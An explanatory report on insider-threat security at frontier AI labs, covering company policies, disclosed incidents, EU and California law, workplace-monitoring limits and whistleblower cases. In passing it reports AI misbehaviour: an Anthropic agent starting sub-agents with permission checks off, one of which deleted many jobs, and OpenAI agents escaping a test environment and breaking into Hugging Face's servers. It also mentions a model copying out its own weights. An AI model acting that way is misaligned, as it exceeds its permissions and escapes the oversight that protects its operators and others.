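Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of future, more capable models, instead of listing the controls those models will need. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

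Anthropic's recommendations go much further on insiders than ASL-3 does. Anthropic recommends that once AI can do the work of a company's researchers, or dramatically speeds up progress, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. It also recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is designed to stop routine operations by leading state hacking groups. For its current models, Anthropic promises only to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

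Anthropic's main plan for watching insiders more closely is a goal it calls "eyes on everything", described in a public roadmap of safety goals last updated in October (Anthropic, 2026). By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. The timing is tight because Anthropic thinks AI that automates research is plausible as early as the beginning of 2027. The roadmap's goals are not binding, and Anthropic has moved other dates on it.

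Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 confirmed that the standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders. According to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the company said no leading developer could yet protect its weights against such insiders or the most capable states. It expected this to get harder because new data centres add places to attack, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close other ways of obtaining a model's abilities.

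### Gaps that Anthropic has disclosed

The same report describes an incident that shows why Anthropic wants fuller records. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent a loosely defined task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

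In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models for about two weeks, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it but, like Google with Ding's uploads, took much longer to notice the problem than to act on it. The contractors did not reach any model weights or customer data.

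Another gap involved far more people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of suspicious requests, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic later found no worrying misuse in the conversations it had kept, which it could search only because it had stored them separately from the log.

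### OpenAI's controls and its employees' warnings

In June 2024, OpenAI described the systems it uses to develop its models. More than one person had to approve access to stores of sensitive weights. An internal service handled requests for permissions, which could expire after a set time. The service used OpenAI's models to suggest narrower permissions than an employee might otherwise request. The network blocked connections to internet addresses not on an approved list. These controls resemble Anthropic's, though OpenAI did not publish a comparable definition of which insiders they should stop.

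The warnings from OpenAI's staff were mostly about code and documents. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that some employees had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to five people familiar with the matter, the employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about their concerns.

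OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work apart from the shared code repository. This does not contradict these warnings, because a company can guard its weights well and still let thousands of people read code that reveals how it trained them. "Much of" also means that some sensitive work may be in the shared repository. However, the sources are anonymous and some of their complaints are years old. One of them agreed with OpenAI that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

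Internal documents can be useful to a spy even if they contain no research, and approval rules for model weights don't protect them. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding the recorder, used the staff AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, now leads a project to secure its internal systems. In August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Staff found the recorder at the end of September, so that discovery can't have prompted the move. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the security programme "doing its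 job".

### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. The September 2025 version recommends RAND's security level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI development, and level 4 for models that could replace whole teams of AI researchers.

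RAND's third level is the first designed to stop insiders. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore need protection only against less capable attackers, as long as it didn't also speed up AI research. Anthropic's position is similar, since both companies recommend much stronger protection against their own staff once AI can do much of their research. Google DeepMind's framework does not specify who may read the weights or how the company monitors employees.

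The Ding case and the study of Facade, Google's detector for unusual access, reveal more about monitoring at Google as a whole. Neither makes clear how far that monitoring extends to Google DeepMind, which may have stricter rules of its own.

### Former intelligence officers

The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and names several of the people involved. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent almost 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include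 David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

These people may help most with threats that leave little trace in an access log. A former counterintelligence officer knows how a foreign intelligence service befriends a target, and can train managers to recognise it or can interview an employee who reports an approach. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied for jobs at the company, and warns that competitors or agents of foreign states could pressure employees after they join. The company told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors insider risk.

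OpenAI has also changed its offices, closing off some areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces" and putting public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, staff outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Unlike limits on data transfers, barriers like these protect conversations.

Hiring experienced people does not guarantee results. Mahairas had run OpenAI's corporate security for more than a year when staff found the recorder, and prosecutors say Alfozan had recorded dozens of meetings. Outsiders can't tell how many other attempts the company stopped in that time.

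### What outsiders have tested

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders examine parts of their security but have published few of the results. The table includes the Ding trial because the defence had a strong reason to look for faults in Google's protection.

| What outsiders examined | Who did it | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general security management | Auditors for certificates such as ISO 27001 | Anthropic received the certificates |
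| The first design of the ASL-3 controls | Outside auditors | They suggested important improvements, which Anthropic has not detailed |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use | A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models | Several new weaknesses, some of them since fixed |
| OpenAI's research systems, by 2024 | A security consultancy that staged attacks | None published |
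| Google's protection of trade secrets | Defence lawyers at Ding's trial | The jury found the measures reasonable |

A certificate shows that a company follows recognised security practices, but not how likely the company is to catch a researcher who copies weights she is allowed to use. The METR test, which ran for three weeks in February and March 2026, came closer to measuring detection, but it involved AI systems rather than employees. According to ai.rud.is, at the time of the August report the monitoring fully covered some of the work of common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal requests in which a model used tools.

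Readers of Anthropic's August report also can't judge for themselves how secure Anthropic's model weights are. The report lists ten controls and mentions caveats about six of them, but Anthropic removed the caveats from the public version and did not say which six they concern. There is a good reason to withhold these details, since they could help a thief. An outside reviewer with the full text could check whether the public summary is fair. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand such a review but had not done so. Anthropic's policy requires one only when a heavily redacted report covers a model capable of automating AI research.

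None of the three companies has published figures showing how well it detects insider threats, such as how many staged thefts its analysts caught, how long they took to catch them and how many false alerts they handled. The test of Facade comes closest to providing such figures, but Google ran it itself.

### Speed against security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued that because of competition, AI companies' leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves against hostile states. The employees who complained to OpenAI's management saw its priorities similarly but thought they were wrong. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also want AI companies to control employees' access more tightly.

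Anthropic's experience only partly supports DePue. When explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 protections alone and at a reasonable cost. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks. To avoid slowing its engineers, it used Claude to help review routine code changes. But it warned that one company might be unable to achieve much stronger protection, and cited RAND's view that reaching the fifth and highest security level would probably require help from the national security services. It is also concerned that if careful developers stop to improve their safeguards, the least careful ones will determine the pace of AI development.

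The amount of staff time that access controls take up depends heavily on what a company restricts. If 200 researchers each request access to weights once a week, and each request takes 15 minutes of the researcher's and approver's combined time, the company loses 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. If it instead divides up access to its code and documents, and 5,000 employees each lose ten minutes a day looking for material or asking for permission, it loses about 830 hours a day, the work of roughly 100 people. Splitting up code may also make AI agents less useful, since they often need to see how different parts of a program fit together.

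Companies may guard weights more strictly than methods because few people need the raw weights, while almost every researcher benefits from knowing what colleagues have tried. But the weaker protection of methods leaves a valuable part of the company's knowledge exposed. A developer could start by restricting access to the few projects whose results would help a rival most, and leave the rest of its code open to staff.

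Anthropic planned a small research environment to measure how much work slows under much stricter security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September because ordinary security improvements were more urgent. The company had also begun to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

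By October the company had built prototype environments and run work in them, though it had put little effort into the physical controls. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments. It has not published how much the prototypes reduced productivity, which both sides of the argument need to know.

The case for speed also depends on a company keeping the lead it gains. If a competitor can copy the weights or hire someone who brings the methods along, the faster company has paid for research that both can use. Tighter access controls are worth some delay when they prevent this, but a company can't easily tell how much delay to accept, because it seldom learns which thefts they prevented.

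## What the law requires and how far employers may watch staff

AI developers adopted most of the controls described so far voluntarily. Since 2025, the European Union and California have made the largest developers accountable for protecting model weights from insiders. Older laws limit how closely employers may watch their staff, whom they may single out, and whom they may punish for reporting a danger.

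### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to secure those models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

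That chapter requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life. It also covers insider risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A company that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and insiders have to be among them. For unreleased models, it agrees to:

- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can reach the weights or might reasonably gain access
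- train staff to recognise and report insider threats
- keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- limit how many people have access, and review their permissions at least every six months
- isolate the models themselves, because the code also treats a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat.

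A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim. METR (2025), in a template for safety frameworks, describes one of the aims as "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights". A developer with no record of who opened its weight store would struggle to show that it had limited such access.

The security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since stealing it would add little danger to the public. It is less clear how the code fits with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover staff who can access the weights. The Commission's AI Office has to decide that.

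According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply with the EU AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order recalls until a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

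### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first US state law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

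These larger companies must publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders, but SB 53 doesn't prescribe background checks, access logs or a second approver. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise little in it.

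Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Under the final law, unauthorised access to model weights or their exfiltration counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, although an analysis for the California Assembly lists both as critical safety incidents. If an engineer sold a checkpoint to a rival and nobody was physically harmed, this rule would not require the company to tell the state.

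The specific insider duties in the EU code and SB 53 cover model weights, but the court cases involving Google, xAI and OpenAI concern documents, code and recorded meetings. The main legal incentive to protect such material is still trade-secret law, which requires companies to take reasonable protective measures.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Internal controls could include vetting staff or managing insider risk, but it isn't established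 that the companies agreed to either.

Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its AI framework, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system for models. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it contained any rules about staff.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Companies offering the most capable models in the EU. They may use the code or another method | Companies that train the largest models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million | Six companies that signed |
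| Start | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Terms on insiders | Background checks, limited access, training and a register of copies | A published description of how the company protects weights | None established |
| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | None known |

### Monitoring at work in Europe

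An access log that names an employee is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer can seldom rely on the employee's consent to collect it, because people who depend on a company for their salary aren't free to refuse. Most companies instead claim a legitimate interest, such as protecting trade secrets, and must weigh it against the intrusion on employees' privacy. They must also tell staff what they record and why, and collect no more than they need.

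A log of who reads model weights is fairly easy to justify, since few people need the weights and a theft could do great harm. Recording every employee's keystrokes is much harder to justify. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect someone, so a company could not normally dismiss someone because of a detector's output unless a human made the decision. The AI Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An insider-threat product that claims to detect anger in a worker's face or voice could fall under this ban.

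Privacy and security conflict over how long a company should keep its logs. The GDPR sets no fixed limit, but France's data-protection authority generally recommends keeping access logs for six months to a year, and longer only with good reason. If Google had deleted its network logs after a year, its search at the end of December 2023 would have found Ding's uploads from 2023 but missed everything he uploaded in the first seven months. An AI developer could reasonably argue for keeping logs from its model-weight storage for several years and logs of ordinary web traffic for a few months.

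The European Court of Human Rights has set further limits under the right to private life. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company recorded an engineer's chats on an account he had opened for work, including messages to his brother and fiancée, and fired him for using it privately. The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him how far its monitoring went, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

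Secret monitoring can still be lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket with large unexplained losses hid cameras over its tills for ten days and caught several workers stealing. The court accepted this because the company had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and filmed a limited area for a short time. The camera OpenAI used in a conference room after staff found a recorder there would probably have passed a similar test, but secretly filming every meeting room for a year as a precaution would not.

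Some countries also give staff a say in monitoring. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, must agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Reaching agreement takes time, but the discussions can reveal harmless reasons for unusual access before the software starts flagging it.

The files a security team keeps on its colleagues can harm people. In 2020 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a German service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Staff found out when a configuration error made the notes accessible to the whole company for several hours.

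### What US employers may read

US employers have much more freedom to monitor their own systems. Federal law bans intercepting private communications, with exceptions for consent and some business uses. A company may also generally read messages stored on an email or chat service it provides. Most employers ask new staff to acknowledge in writing that they have no privacy on company equipment, and New York requires private employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. In California, employees of larger companies can ask to see the personal information their employer has collected about them.

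Private accounts have more legal protection than company systems, even when an employee opens them on a company laptop. In 2008 a federal court in New York found that a fitness company had broken the law by reading a former employee's private email with a password he had left saved on its computer. Google could search its own network logs for Ding's uploads, but the FBI needed a warrant to obtain the contents of his cloud accounts.

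California also bars employers from demanding access to personal social media, which state law defines to include text messages. Employers may still ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation, though that is when an employee will find it hardest to refuse.

Federal law largely bars private companies from using lie detectors, which US intelligence agencies use on their own staff. A narrow exception lets an employer test someone it reasonably suspects when investigating a specific theft or similar loss. Companies also may not use their systems to spy on employees who are discussing pay or organising a union.

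### National origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans most US employers from treating people worse because of their national origin. A rule that raised the risk score of everyone born in China or Saudi Arabia would be very hard to defend. The Act has an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance, but few AI researchers need a clearance.

Rules about conduct are safer, though they can still affect some groups more than others. Google's network limits for staff travelling to China apply to everyone who makes the trip, but people with parents there make it more often. Under Title VII, an employer may have to show that a rule with such an effect is necessary for the business. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases about such effects low priority, but employees can still bring them. A developer could reduce the effect by lending travellers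 a clean laptop instead of treating the trip as a warning sign.

Export rules sometimes require a company to consider citizenship. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in a US office can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the company may need a licence first. Employers that apply these rules too broadly can be penalised for discrimination. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had discriminated against some non-citizens. The company had combined the checks with the separate process of verifying new staff's right to work in the US.

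The EU bans workplace discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, but its main directive on the subject does not cover treating people differently because of their nationality. National laws may add protection.

### When a whistleblower looks like a thief

Suppose a researcher, H. Peters, comes to believe that her company has concealed test results showing that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She searches for the test reports, opens 60 documents from a team she doesn't work with, and copies 12 of them to a USB stick. She then starts using Signal, a private messaging app, to ask an outside expert whether she has understood them correctly. A detector that compares her behavior with her colleagues' would rightly give her a high risk score, because a spy might do the same things.

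The analyst can't distinguish Peters from a spy by reading the log, because they differ in their purpose and in whom they tell. Much also depends under US law on who receives the information.

| Who receives the evidence | Possible protection for Peters |
|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | SB 53 if managing such risks is part of her job. California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably suspects a breach of the law |
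| California's attorney general or a federal authority | The same two laws |
| Her own lawyer, in confidence | Immunity under federal trade-secret law, if the purpose is to report suspected lawbreaking |
| An outside evaluator or a journalist | Usually none of these laws |

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal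 reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

Peters works on making models faster, so SB 53 might not protect her. It also leaves out contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened other safeguards. The general law covers all employees but protects them only if they suspect a breach of law, and a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law.

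Copying the documents is a further risk. Trade-secret immunity covers disclosing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but it does not clearly cover taking whole folders home. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's claim against an employee who was filmed carrying out boxes of documents. He had given them to his lawyer, but the court wanted evidence of what they contained and how he meant to use them. The EU's whistleblowing directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, is clearer. It shields people from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

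### Three researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The company's first statement accused them of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The word "accessing" suggests OpenAI may have looked at which files they opened, but it has not described the investigation. No public evidence connects the firings to the inquiry into the hidden recorder, which began at about the same time.

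*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

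OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later described a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert, which the researchers deny. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The terms on which the company got access to the phones are not publicly known.

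Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. Many people who work on security or talk to journalists use them routinely, and so do people who want to hide something. Because the messages are deleted, neither side has the records it would need to prove its case, and the researchers can't easily show that their chats were harmless. A company may reasonably ban such messages for work, as long as it tells staff beforehand. The fairness of the firings depends more on whether OpenAI had such a rule than on the researchers' use of disappearing messages, and the public accounts don't establish whether it did.

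SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers even if they had sent METR or Greenblatt real evidence of danger, because neither is a public authority or part of the company. In their defence, the researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. California employers can generally dismiss people without proving misconduct, provided the real reason is lawful.

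On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Their letter also mentions two employees who, months before the Hugging Face breach, had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Citing the New York Times, the letter says executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, OpenAI had good reason to want more internal criticism.

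OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it accused the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of leaking and fired him. He says he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material, an account that thezvi discusses at length in *OpenAI #8*. He had earlier sent board members a memo warning that the company was poorly protected against theft by foreign states. OpenAI denied that his security warnings led to the firing. That June, current and former staff of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. SB 53 has since given some of these staff an anonymous internal channel and protection for reports to the authorities, but no protected route to an independent organisation.

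### Trust and willingness to report

The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Nobody has published measurements of such an effect at an AI developer, so the best evidence comes from other workplaces, and it is mixed.

Monitoring can reduce theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 US restaurants that introduced software to flag suspicious transactions by waiting staff. Identifiable theft fell by about 22 percent, and revenue rose by about 7 percent. But the software looked for a few well-understood forms of theft at the till, which are much easier to define than improper reading of research documents.

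In other settings, monitoring seems to make people behave worse. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Stripped of Agency*, gave about 200 US employees tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people taking less responsibility for their own conduct when they feel watched, though the effect was weaker among employees who thought their employer treated them fairly. A short online task may not tell us much about how engineers would behave when misconduct could send them to prison.

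Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of more than 23,000 workers in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but did find a small increase in stress. Workers had better attitudes when their employer was open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. Most of these systems measure how hard people work, so a log that covers only access to model weights may bother staff less.

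None of these studies measured whether monitored employees still report a colleague or admit a mistake. Security teams depend on such reports, and a single well-known dismissal could discourage them more than years of routine logging. Feedback had an effect in the phishing study by Lain and colleagues, so the company's response probably matters.

Monitoring can also reveal who used an anonymous reporting channel. If Peters opens the reporting page from her work laptop, the web traffic log will record her name and the time. An administrator who sees a complaint arrive at 15:42 can look up who visited the page at 15:40. The company can prevent this by having an outside firm run the channel, telling staff to use their own devices, and excluding the page from its logs. It can also require someone outside a named employee's management chain to approve any search of that employee's records, so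 that a manager accused in a complaint can't order a search for its author.
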